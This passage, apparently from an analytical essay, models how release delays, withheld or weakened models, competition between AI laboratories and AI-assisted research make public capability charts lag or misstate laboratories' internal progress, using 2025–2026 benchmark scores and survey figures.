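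Withholding a model doesn't in itself change the slope. The laboratory in the earlier example completes a model every six months, each 7.5 points better than the last, and leads the public by 5 points on average. If it releases only every second model, still four months after completion, the public frontier rises by 15 points once a year instead of 7.5 points twice a year. The released models lie on the same line as before, but the average lead grows to 8.75 points. Like any other single increase in the delay, the change in policy produces one longer plateau, and then the old slope resumes.

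The slope changes if companies withhold a growing share of their models, or if the withheld models improve faster than the released ones. If a laboratory's private research models gain 20 points a year and its products gain 15, the public chart falls another 5 points behind every year, even if the laboratory releases each product the day it is finished.

In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 participants clearly addressed what laboratories would do with models capable of AI research. Half expected the laboratories to keep them internal, and a fifth expected public deployment. Participants also named pressures against keeping models internal, including the need for revenue, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting about capabilities.

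An omitted model can bias the measured slope in either direction, depending on its date. Leaving out a strong recent model makes internal progress look too slow, while leaving out a strong model from 2022 makes it look too fast, because the laboratory started from a higher level than that of its released models. An analyst who adds this year's internal models to a public chart should therefore look for old ones as well.

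### Weaker public versions

A company can also release a weaker version of a model and keep the full one. One participant in the interviews expected laboratories to train a large base model, keep it private because it would be uneconomical to serve and rivals could copy its abilities from its outputs, and use it to train the cheaper models they sell. If q(t) is the number of points that the public version loses, then

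P(t) = C(t − D) − q(t).

If the delay is constant and internal capability grows in a straight line, the public slope is b − q′, where b is the internal slope and q′ is the rate at which the loss grows. The public slope therefore differs from the internal one only when the loss changes. For example, if the loss grows from 2 points to 5 over a year, 15 points of internal progress appear as 12 in the public trend.

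For time horizons, q is a number of doublings, so the ratio between the two versions' horizons has to stay constant for the slope to be unchanged. Suppose the full model's horizon doubles every 4 months, and the public version's horizon falls from 80% of the full model's to 50% over a year. The loss grows from 0.32 doublings to 1, so the public horizon doubles 2.32 times in the year instead of three times, and the measured doubling time is 5.2 months.

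Under-reporting of infections works the same way. *Early analysis of the Australian COVID-19 epidemic* explains that its estimated trends are robust if health authorities miss a constant share of cases, but that pronounced changes in that share could alter them.

Anthropic's models from spring 2026 give an idea of the size of q. A company statement quoted in the discussion of *Over eight months of progress in two* describes a line through eight Anthropic models up to Claude Opus 4.6, with a slope of about 13.6 AECI points a year. Claude Opus 4.7, which customers could use, scored about 1.0 point above the line, and Claude Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above it. Relative to the trend, the two were 4.8 points apart, or about four months of progress at the old pace. One such pair measures q at only one time, so an analyst would need another pair from a different period to find q′.

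Unlike the delay, q can be negative, because a company may improve a model between the end of its training and its release. If these improvements grow from one model to the next, the public slope is steeper than the slope of the scores at completion.

Public scores aren't enough to distinguish a growing delay from a growing loss. If the public frontier rises by 11.25 points a year, the internal one could be rising by 15, with either a delay that grows by 3 months a year or a loss that grows by 3.75 points a year. The public eventually gets every model at full strength if the delay is growing, but may never get the full version of any of them if the loss is growing.

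## Releases timed to competitors

Competition between laboratories could make release delays lengthen or shorten steadily for a long time, with the direction depending on how close the race is. The effect on a public chart depends on how many laboratories are near the front, because the chart plots only the best model from any of them.

### The best of several laboratories

Let Cᵢ(t) be the best model inside laboratory i at time t, and Dᵢ that laboratory's release delay. The public frontier is then

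P(t) = maxᵢ Cᵢ(t − Dᵢ),

the highest value over all laboratories, while the internal frontier is maxᵢ Cᵢ(t). The laboratory with the best internal model need not have the best public one. Say laboratory A has a model at 160 points and a delay of six months, laboratory B has one at 158 and a delay of two months, and both improve by 15 points a year. A's best public model stands at 152.5 and B's at 155.5. The public frontier is B's, and it trails the internal frontier by 4.5 points, or 3.6 months of A's progress, which is neither company's release delay. A could lengthen its delay from six months to a year without moving the public frontier at all. It would have to cut the delay below 3.6 months before anyone reading the chart noticed.

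The public frontier is the capability of the best model released so far, so one leading laboratory can raise it alone by releasing sooner. A longer delay lowers the frontier only if no rival is selling an equally good model.

Early 2026 provides examples of both strong and weak masking. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came out on the same day, 5 February, and Epoch AI scores them at 155.85 and 155.55. If OpenAI had held its model back for a month, the public frontier would have been 0.3 points lower for four weeks. On the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 tied for first place among public models in April with 57 points, according to R&D World, so a delay to either would have left the top score unchanged. No other public model matched GPT-5.5 Pro when it came out on 23 April with 161.29 points on Epoch AI's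 index. Without the GPT-5.5 models, the public frontier would have been 3.4 points lower for five weeks. The difference would have shrunk to 0.3 points by 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with 161.00, even if OpenAI had still not released GPT-5.5. This assumes that Anthropic would have kept to the same dates.

### Close races and clear leads

In a close race, a model that would lead for seven weeks leads for only three if its developer waits four more weeks to release it. OpenAI risked much less when it held GPT-4 back for about seven months, since GPT-4 went on to lead Epoch's index for 352 days after its release. If each leader lasted only seven weeks, about four models would take and lose the lead in those seven months. Close rivals therefore have a reason to release slightly earlier than one another. While this keeps shortening their delays, the trend in released models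 is steeper than the trend that includes unreleased ones.

A laboratory with a clear lead, however, can stay ahead in the market without selling its best model. For example, a leader might improve by 20 points a year while its rival improves by 14 and releases everything immediately. The leader always sells a model one point better than the rival's and holds back anything stronger. The table starts when the leader's best model is only one point ahead.

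| Year | Rival's model | Public frontier | Leader's best internal model | Hidden lead | Lag of the public frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 151 | 151 | 0 points | 0 months |
| 1 | 164 | 165 | 171 | 6 points | 3.6 months |
| 2 | 178 | 179 | 191 | 12 points | 7.2 months |
| 3 | 192 | 193 | 211 | 18 points | 10.8 months |

The public record rises by 14 points a year, the same rate as the rival, although the laboratory that sets the record is improving by 20. Its hidden lead therefore grows by 6 points a year. The laboratory takes 0.3 years to improve by that much, so the lag grows by 0.3 years each year. The formula for a changing delay gives the same public slope, 20 × (1 − 0.3) = 14. The one-point margin doesn't affect the slope. With a margin of three points, the public line would be two points higher and just as steep.

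If a leader improves at slope f and a rival at slope s, the lag grows by 1 − s/f months each month. If the leader speeds up from 20 points a year to 28, the lag grows by half a month each month, while the public frontier still rises by 14 points a year. Outsiders would not see the acceleration until the rival also sped up or the leader changed its policy. If the leader released everything at the end of the second year, the public frontier would jump by 12 points in a day, which is more than ten months of progress at the old public pace.

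The policy is hard to carry out because the leader does not know in advance how the rival's next model will score. It must either guess or wait until the rival overtakes it and then release a stronger model it has held back. The leader also gives up whatever customers would have paid for the better model.

### What economic models say about withholding

Economists have computed how two firms behave when each can stockpile product improvements and choose when to release them. In every period, each firm decides how much to spend on research and whether to pay to release a new version. The outcome depends on how readily customers switch between the two products.

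If the products are near substitutes, both firms spend heavily and release often while neither is far ahead. Once one has a large enough stock of unreleased improvements, the other gives up, and the winner slows down. If the products differ moderately, the leader sometimes holds back while the follower does almost no research, because the leader would respond to any success by releasing its stock. If the products differ a lot, both firms can avoid building a large lead, since one would cause both to spend heavily.

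These results fit the intuition that close rivals release quickly and a secure leader can wait. They fit the worked example less well, because it assumes that the leader keeps improving at full speed while withholding models. In the computed markets, the leader that slows its releases also slows its research, so the internal slope falls along with the public one and the hidden lead grows less. Unlike these firms, an AI laboratory has a reason to keep up its research, because it can use an unreleased model in its own work.

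The computations also assume two firms, customers who always buy from one of them, and full knowledge of each other's stock. More than two laboratories compete at the AI frontier, and they can't see each other's unreleased models unless somebody publishes or leaks the scores. In the computations, making a release more expensive can also make releases more frequent, because a follower then finds it harder to catch up, so leading is worth more and both firms compete harder to lead. A costly testing requirement therefore might not lengthen the gaps between releases.

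*Delaying Product Introduction in a Duopoly* (Dawid and Gezer, 2019) studies a simpler choice, in which two firms sell the same established product and only one can also introduce a new one, at a cost. The best date for the innovator depends on that cost and on each firm's capacity for the old product. Similarly, an AI laboratory that earns well from its current model might delay replacing it. But Dawid and Gezer assume that the innovator can commit to a date, which AI companies often fail to do, and that the rival has no new product of its own.

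Withholding a model can also serve the public. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a laboratory that can give a new AI model to defenders of computer systems before attackers get it. The best head start balances the defenders' gain against the losses from delaying the general release. A close rival would presumably increase those losses, since customers could switch during the delay, and so shorten the best head start.

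### Changes of lead since 2024

Epoch AI counts 17 models that took the top place on its index between February 2024 and June 2026, starting with Claude 3 Opus, which ended GPT-4's long lead. The median lead lasted about seven weeks. After GPT-4, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days.

These figures are weaker evidence of a close race than they seem. Epoch counts models, and OpenAI's new models often overtook its own earlier ones, so only about eight of the 17 took the lead from another laboratory. Epoch also counts any increase, however small, so a slight revision of the scores can reverse a lead. When Claude Fable 5 appeared in June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Epoch had it one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro and called this Anthropic's first lead since 2024, but the table behind Epoch's count has GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points.

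A leading laboratory that releases only enough to stay ahead could also produce frequent changes in first place. Each time a rival releases a better model, the rival takes first place until the leader releases a stronger model it had held back. The size of each lead is more informative than the number of changes, because such a leader would beat its rivals by a small and fairly steady amount. The next table compares each record-setting model from November 2025 to April 2026 with the best model that another laboratory had released by that day.

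| Record-setting model | Release | ECI | Best rival | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | 153.43 | GPT-5 Pro, 150.48 | 2.95 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 11 December 2025 | 154.72 | Gemini 3 Pro, 153.43 | 1.29 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | 5 February 2026 | 155.85 | Claude Opus 4.6, 155.55 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 March 2026 | 157.91 | Claude Opus 4.6, 155.55 | 2.36 |
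| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 23 April 2026 | 161.29 | Claude Opus 4.7, 156.31 | 4.98 |

OpenAI's lead grew from 0.3 to 5 points in eleven weeks, and the company twice replaced its own leading model although no rival had passed it. A company releasing only enough progress to stay one point ahead would have had no reason to do either. But OpenAI's April release may have been an attempt to catch up with an unreleased model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, rather than to stay ahead of public ones. Anthropic had published the model's scores on 7 April, and it led on 17 of 18 benchmarks, according to R&D World. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, it scored 77.8 against 57.7 for GPT-5.4.

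Anthropic's own releases that spring look more like those of a leader that ships just enough to match its competitors, though the close scores are weaker evidence of this than they appear. While it held Mythos back, Anthropic sold Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 156.31 points against 156.22 for GPT-5.4. Opus 4.8 followed in May with 158.27, against 158.63 for GPT-5.5, and Fable 5 in June with 161.00, against 161.29 for GPT-5.5 Pro. But OpenAI's four models are so closely spaced that a score picked at random between 156 and 161.5 has an even chance of landing within 0.4 points of one of them, and the uncertainty range of each Claude score is ten or eleven points wide. Anthropic also advertised its lead by publishing the Mythos scores, and the reasons it gave for waiting were security and cost.

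The public record fits a close race for most of the period since 2024, with Mythos as a possible exception. It can't rule out a larger hidden lead at any laboratory that kept its scores secret.

### Releases that fall close together

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic launched an upgrade to Claude at almost the same minute. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.3-Codex drops as Anthropic upgrades Claude* describes OpenAI's announcement as timed to coincide with Anthropic's. On 1 September, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, and two days later OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra.

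Companies that release models this often will sometimes release them close together by chance. Between 13 November 2025 and 9 June 2026, OpenAI released five main models, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5, and Anthropic and Google together released ten Claude and Gemini models. If the companies had all chosen their dates independently, the expected number of pairs in which OpenAI and a rival released models within two days of each other would be 1.2. There was one such pair, the February one.

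It is somewhat more surprising that the two releases fell on the same day, but companies have habits about which weekday they release on. By Epoch's dates, all five OpenAI releases and four of the ten by its rivals were on a Thursday. The period had 30 Thursdays, and if the companies had picked theirs at random, the chance of at least one shared day would have been 54%. A launch in the same minute is harder to attribute to chance, but it requires moving a release by only hours or days, which is too little to affect a chart that covers years.

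Rivals can also finish similar models at similar times because they buy the same generation of chips or adopt the same new training method, so evidence that a company moved a release date has to come from its plans. GPT-5.2 is the best-documented case of such a move.

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. On 1 December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo, putting more resources into ChatGPT and postponing other projects, including advertising (Fortune 2025, citing The Information). Later that week, The Verge reported that OpenAI would release GPT-5.2 on 9 December (via 9to5Mac). According to the same report, OpenAI had planned the launch for later in the month but moved it forward because of pressure from competitors (reprinted by TechYes). OpenAI released the model on 11 December.

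OpenAI executives said it was incorrect to see GPT-5.2 as a response to Gemini 3, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025). They said the company develops several releases at once and had worked on this one for many months. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, quotes Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, as saying that the code red helped with the release but was not why it came out that week. Selected customers had already been testing the model for several weeks, so OpenAI must have completed it before the code red.

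The long development doesn't contradict The Verge's report, because a company can finish a model for its own reasons and then choose the release date with a rival in mind. Only the date affects the release delay. Simo's denial does concern the date, but neither an anonymous source nor a company spokesperson is a fully reliable witness. Even if the original date was 31 December, OpenAI gained only 20 days, worth about 0.8 points at a trend of 14 points a year. The public slope would be 25% too steep over a year only if the leading laboratories shortened their release delays by three months during that year. That would take more than four 20-day shifts, none of them later reversed.

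Rivalry may have affected development more than release timing. Simo described the code red as a way to concentrate resources on one area, with more of them going to ChatGPT. If pressure from Google led OpenAI to build better models sooner, the steeper public curve would reflect real progress rather than a change in the delay before release.

### Computing capacity, cost and stock-market listings

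A lab may have a model ready to release before its rivals but lack the computing capacity to serve it. The Verge reported in its coverage of GPT-5.2 that OpenAI's planned release dates often shift because of development problems, server capacity, and rivals' announcements. These shifts can make a release earlier or later, so they mostly make delays irregular rather than steadily longer or shorter.

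The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) describes draft announcements that Anthropic had exposed by mistake. In them, Anthropic called Mythos "very expensive for us to serve" and said it was working to make the model much more efficient before any general release. Anthropic described the documents as early drafts, so they show what the company was considering but not necessarily its final reasons. If each new generation costs more to serve and takes longer to make affordable, release delays will grow even among close rivals. Cheaper chips or more efficient models would shorten them again.

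R&D World infers that a general shortage of computing capacity helped decide who got access to Mythos. It notes that OpenAI closed its video generator Sora in March 2026, saying it needed the processors for coding and business products and for an unreleased model codenamed Spud. In April, Anthropic stopped customers from using their Claude subscriptions with outside agent software, and a manager there said the company had to manage its capacity. Both decisions show that capacity was scarce, but not that the scarcity determined when a frontier model was released.

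The evidence for stock-market motives is weaker. The Decoder expected OpenAI and Anthropic to time the release of their strongest models to suit the share offerings they were planning for later in 2026, but it cited no document or statement from either company.

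## Internal models used to build their successors

Before a laboratory releases a model, its staff can use it to write code, run experiments and prepare the next training run. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, saw a possible sign of this in OpenAI's figures. The median OpenAI researcher used about $150 worth of coding agents a day in early July and about $600 in late August. Willison's best guess is that the jump began when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, OpenAI's researchers were using Astra at least a month before its customers.

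The claim that using internal models to build their successors accelerates progress often appears with the claim that outsiders can't see the acceleration in public data, but the two need separate evidence. If the release delay is a constant D months, the public frontier accelerates exactly as the internal one did, D months later, so outsiders miss at most the latest D months of the acceleration. It stays hidden for longer only if the delay grows or if the public versions of models fall further behind the full ones.

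### A rising slope seen through a delay

Suppose the internal slope rises steadily, by c points a year every year. The internal frontier is then

C(t) = a + bt + ct²/2,

and its slope at time t is b + ct. With a constant delay, P(t) = C(t − D), so the public slope is

P′(t) = b + c(t − D) = C′(t) − cD.

The public chart understates the current slope by the delay times the rate at which the slope is rising. If the slope is constant, only the level is wrong.

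Suppose the internal slope rises steadily from 15 to 30 points a year over 12 months, and models are released after a 4-month delay. At the end of the 12 months, the public slope equals the internal slope from 4 months earlier, which is 25 points a year. The public slope has therefore risen by two thirds, although the internal slope has doubled. If the internal slope then stays at 30, the public slope reaches 30 four months later.

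The gap in points grows although the delay doesn't. It equals the delay times the average internal slope over the last D months:

C(t) − P(t) = D × (C′(t) − cD/2).

At the start of the year the gap is 15/3 = 5 points. Over the last four months the internal slope averages 27.5 points a year, so the gap at the end is about 9.2 points. An outsider who learned that the laboratories' lead had nearly doubled in points might wrongly conclude that they were holding models back for longer.

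The same happens with time horizons. If the internal pace rises steadily over a year from two doublings a year to four, the internal doubling time falls from 6 months to 3. With a 4-month delay, the public doubling time is 3.6 months at the end of that year. Over the same year, the best internal model's horizon goes from 1.6 times as long as the best public model's to 2.3 times as long.

If the delay also changes, the factor 1 − D′ multiplies the public slope. The next table shows what an outsider would measure at the end of the same year, assuming the delay was steady beforehand, so the public slope started at 15.

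| Delay during the year | Public slope at the end | Apparent increase in pace | True increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 4 months | 25 | 67% | 100% |
| Grows from 1 month to 4 | 18.8 | 25% | 100% |
| Grows from 4 months to 7 | 15.9 | 6% | 100% |
| Shrinks from 7 months to 4 | 31.3 | 108% | 100% |

If the release delay grows by a quarter of a month each month, a doubling in the pace of progress looks like a 25% increase, or almost no increase if the delay was already long. A delay that shrinks at the same rate happens to cancel the error almost exactly.

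### Exponential and runaway growth

With a steadily rising slope, the shortfall stays at 5 points a year and matters less as the slope gets steeper. Other kinds of acceleration behave differently. If the pace itself grows exponentially at a rate g, then C′(t) = b × e^(gt) and

P′(t) = e^(−gD) × C′(t).

The public slope is then a fixed proportion of the internal one. If the pace doubles every year and the delay is four months, the proportion is always 79%. A forecaster who fits an exponential curve to the public slope will get the right growth rate but will date each stage four months late.

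The error is worst if progress runs towards infinity at a fixed date. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call this an intelligence explosion: AI capabilities "go to infinity in finite time". In a simple version, the slope is inversely proportional to the time left, τ, so the internal slope is k/τ and the public slope is k/(τ + D). The ratio between them is

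τ/(τ + D).

A time horizon follows this pattern if each doubling takes, say, 10% less time than the one before. The table assumes a 3-month delay and an internal slope of 30 points a year when 12 months are left.

| Time left | Internal slope | Public slope | Public as share of internal | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 30 | 24 | 80% | 6.7 |
| 6 months | 60 | 40 | 67% | 12.2 |
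| 3 months | 120 | 60 | 50% | 20.8 |
| 1 month | 360 | 90 | 25% | 41.6 |

Some limit would stop the growth before it reached infinity, but as long as progress followed such a curve, the public slope would become less and less informative. An outsider who recognised the pattern and fitted it perfectly would still expect the explosion three months too late, an error that would matter much more with three months left than with two years left.

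### Confirming a bend

Outsiders will notice an acceleration later than the delay alone implies, because a few high scores could be chance. Suppose the public slope changes overnight from 15 to 30 points a year, a record-setting model comes out every two months, and random error in the scores has a standard deviation of 2 points, which is about what Epoch's published ranges suggest. The slope of a line fitted to n models has a standard error of

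s / (h × √(n(n² − 1)/12)),

where s is the standard deviation of the scores and h the time between models in years. For three models this is 8.5 points a year, so an apparent rise of 15 is still less than twice the error. For four models it is 5.4, and the rise is fairly clear. Four models at two-month intervals span six months. With a release delay of four months, outsiders would confirm the change about ten months after it happened inside the laboratories. For a smaller change, from 15 to 20 points a year, they would need seven models and would confirm it after about sixteen months.

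METR first suspected the 2024 acceleration from six models and confirmed it only in January 2026, according to *METR Time Horizons*. In spring 2026, Todd thought it was too early to tell whether Claude Mythos marked another acceleration, because it was a single data point and Anthropic might have trained it with an unusually large increase in computing power that it couldn't repeat.

Laboratory staff can confirm a bend in the capability trend sooner than the public can, because they see each model before its release and also have the scores of models that are never released. Peter Wildeford may well be right that the latest acceleration is visible only with internal models included, but that can't stay true for long if the delay between training and release is constant. The three unreleased Anthropic models that The Indian Express lists finished training between July and October 2026. With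 a four-month delay, they would come out between November 2026 and February 2027, and the public curve should then bend. If it hasn't bent by the middle of 2027, the delay has grown, the public versions are weaker, or the acceleration was smaller than it looked.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

How much this matters depends on how strongly AI progress speeds up further AI research. Almost everyone agrees that AI now helps with AI research, but that help doesn't necessarily make progress accelerate. If ideas become harder to find at the same rate as the tools improve, progress continues at a constant rate.

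Cunningham and colleagues, economists from METR and several universities, model this as a loop. Researchers improve algorithmic efficiency, which reduces the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability. Better algorithms produce more capable models, which help find further improvements. In their model, if the product of three elasticities exceeds 1, the loop produces a "self-sustaining acceleration", one that continues even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stop growing. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another.

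- The return to research is how much algorithmic efficiency rises, in the long run, with research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the paper sets this at 1.
- The response of capability to algorithms is about 6.5, if one takes capability as the exponential of the ECI. In practice, making training 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 ECI points.
- The response of research effort to capability is the unknown. For the product to exceed 1, it has to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

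One extra ECI point would therefore have to raise research effort by at least 15%. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering. Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. A gain of 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

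The product is about 0.56 on these figures, so the loop can't keep accelerating progress on its own, but it still amplifies other inputs. By the paper's equations, a permanent 1% increase in human research effort would eventually raise algorithmic efficiency by 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3%, instead of 1%. Progress speeds up while the loop is getting stronger, which can distort the public slope even if no explosion follows. If the loop's strength then levels off and the other inputs keep growing as before, progress settles at a higher constant rate and the public slope gradually becomes accurate again.

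The threshold is sensitive to its inputs. The paper uses an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but it also lists an estimate of tenfold growth. With tenfold growth and everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, below the rough estimate of 9%. Research effort may also be growing faster than assumed, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort is growing fivefold each year while algorithmic efficiency only triples, the threshold rises to about 23%.

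The 9% is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and engineering is only part of research. But the 9% is also an average over more than a year, during which the benefit of each extra point seems to have grown. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

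Even a loop above the threshold might speed up progress only briefly. If AI improves one part of the training process and not another, the neglected part eventually limits the whole. Some parts can improve only so much. For example, code that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can become at most twice as fast. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares autonomous agents to robots that pick only the low-hanging apples in an orchard. Experiments also need computing power, and some algorithmic improvements help only in larger training runs, so developers may need more chips before they can benefit from better ideas.

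Such a spurt might show up more strongly in public measures than in the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is most likely in work that a program can check, such as code and mathematics, and most of METR's tasks are of this kind. A steeper curve on those tasks would then reflect real progress, but only in a narrow range of work.

### What laboratories report about automation

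*When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026. Claude's share of the code is weak evidence of who chose the experiments or how much faster the research went.

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out clearly specified research work under human direction, including some tasks that would take a skilled researcher days. In the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in over half of the 4–8-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. OpenAI also counted 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in its research organisation. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, regardless of how much the agent achieves. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning.

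The success rates come closer to measuring useful work. In a November sequel with the same main title, OpenAI estimated that in October agents completed on their own 46% of research tasks that would take a person an estimated 2–4 hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of 4–8-hour tasks, up from 13%. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that part of the improvement may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate.

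OpenAI also asked its researchers who came up with the main ideas behind its latest models. For GPT-6 Astra, researchers in pre-training, the first and largest phase of training, credited people with all of them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some described developing ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, and one said his idea worked well only after the agent suggested a change. Researchers in post-training still credited people with every idea they named. The agent's contribution is small and started from a low level, but it is in the part of research where automation had been weakest.

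OpenAI itself warns that the overall pace probably won't keep up with such figures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate take up a growing share of researchers' time. For example, if automation eliminated half of the time a project takes, the project would only be twice as fast.

Surveys of employees are even weaker evidence. In METR's early-2025 experiment, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. METR (2026) found that by late 2025 AI reduced task time by 18% for programmers from the original group and by 4% for new recruits, though neither result was clearly different from zero. The true gain may be larger, because programmers left out of the experiment the tasks on which AI helped them most. These results predate the agents of 2026, for which no comparable experiment exists.

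### From lines of code to research speed

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tries to infer the speed of research from how much code people produce. Anthropic had reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI doesn't help with the other half. In a standard economic model, called Cobb-Douglas, research output then rises by

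U = M^β = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8,

where M is the increase in code and β the share of time once spent on it.

Kwa finds that an eightfold increase in code raises researchers' total output by a similar factor whether or not extra code can make up for other work, such as thinking and planning. If code is of little use without more of the other work, researchers will spend less of their time coding. They can then produce eight times as much code only if AI has made them about 23 times as fast at it, and the time this frees raises total output by a factor of 2.75. If code can largely replace other work, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, so they need to be only about four times as fast to produce eight times as much code, and total output rises by a factor of about 3.1.

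Speeding up researchers speeds up research by a smaller factor, because research also depends on computing power. Kwa uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which research speed is researcher speed to the power 0.55 times computing power to the power 0.45. If computing power stays the same, making researchers 2.8 times as fast makes research about 1.8 times as fast. Doubling the speed of research would require researchers to be 3.5 times as fast, so Kwa sees no conflict between the 2.8 figure and Anthropic's statement in April that AI had sped up its progress by well under a factor of two.

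The weak point is the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. AI tends to write longer code for the same function. In METR's early-2025 experiment, programmers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines with AI as without it, and correcting for the middle of that range lowers Kwa's estimate for researchers to about 2. People also write code they wouldn't have bothered with before, such as elaborate charts for a single check. Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's, argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is nearer 2.5 than 8. By Kwa's formulas, research would then be only 1.3 times as fast.

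Kwa replies that wordiness can't explain most of the recent growth. Code per person was already 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI wrote most of it, and it has more than tripled since. He doesn't think the newer models are much wordier. His reply addresses the code's length better than its value, since people are more willing to write code they don't need when it's easier to produce. His final estimate for researchers is about 2.5.

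The quarterly figures also indicate roughly how much research feedback could distort the public slope. The last two columns show the results of Kwa's formulas, with no correction for code quality.

| Quarter | Code per person (2021–2024 = 1) | Researcher speed | Research speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.29 |
| Q1 2026 | 5.8 | 2.4 | 1.62 |
| Q2 2026 | 8.0 | 2.8 | 1.77 |

If capability rises at a rate proportional to research speed and every model is released three months after completion, the public slope in each quarter reflects the research speed of the previous quarter. It would have been 21% too low in the first quarter of 2026 and 8% too low in the second. The error shrank because research speed rose less in the second quarter, even though research was faster than ever. The public slope would stay far from the true one only if feedback kept strengthening quickly every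 quarter.

### Performance on real research tasks

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks the benchmark curves exaggerate how useful AI is for research. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their own agents to estimate the length of tasks the agents complete 80% of the time. His estimate is tasks that take a person about 16 minutes for OpenAI's agents and 9 minutes for Google's. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Extrapolating METR's benchmark from ECI scores gives horizons of roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

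Some of this difference comes from how people measure a task's length. METR times skilled programmers, but a specialist who knows the project can be up to ten times as fast. Adjusting for a tenfold difference would still leave a factor of three or four unexplained. A constant factor affects only the level of the trend. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at one doubling every four months, real work would trail the benchmark by 20 months but improve at the same pace.

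Naam's stronger claim is that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks rose far more slowly between June and October than the METR trend or the forecast scenario *AI 2027* implied. If he is right, the benchmarks overstate how fast AI is becoming useful to researchers, and a strong feedback loop is less plausible.

OpenAI's results for longer tasks look quite different. In March its agents completed 23% of 2–4-hour tasks, and in October they completed 35% of 4–8-hour tasks. The length of task they could complete at a similar success rate therefore more than doubled in seven months. A rough curve through each month's two figures, with each range of task lengths plotted at its midpoint, shows how both findings can be true.

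| Success rate | Task length in March | Task length in October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% row is only a rough guide because it extends the curve to tasks much shorter than those it is based on, though its October value matches Naam's. Agents seem to have become much more likely to complete long tasks but only slightly more reliable on short ones. Changes in what researchers delegate could have affected either row. Researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder tasks of the same length, which would hide progress, or may learn which tasks the agents handle well and delegate those, which would exaggerate it.

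The row that matters for research feedback depends on how researchers use the agents. A researcher who can check a result in a few minutes gains a lot from an agent that succeeds half the time on two-hour tasks. But an agent that gets each step right 80% of the time will get ten steps right in a row, with nobody checking, only 11% of the time. Naam's figures are therefore better evidence against fully automated research in the near future than against a large gain from AI assistants.

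Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of Anthropic's recent acceleration, whereas METR attributes most of it to AI. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but finds it hard to say by how much. The current error in the public slope is cD whether money or AI is making the internal slope rise, but the cause affects how long the error lasts. Spending can't keep accelerating once it reaches the limits of what investors will fund and chip factories can supply, and the public slope would then catch up within one release delay. A strengthening feedback loop could keep the internal slope rising for longer, and the public slope would trail it throughout.

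## How long release delays have been from 2022 to 2026

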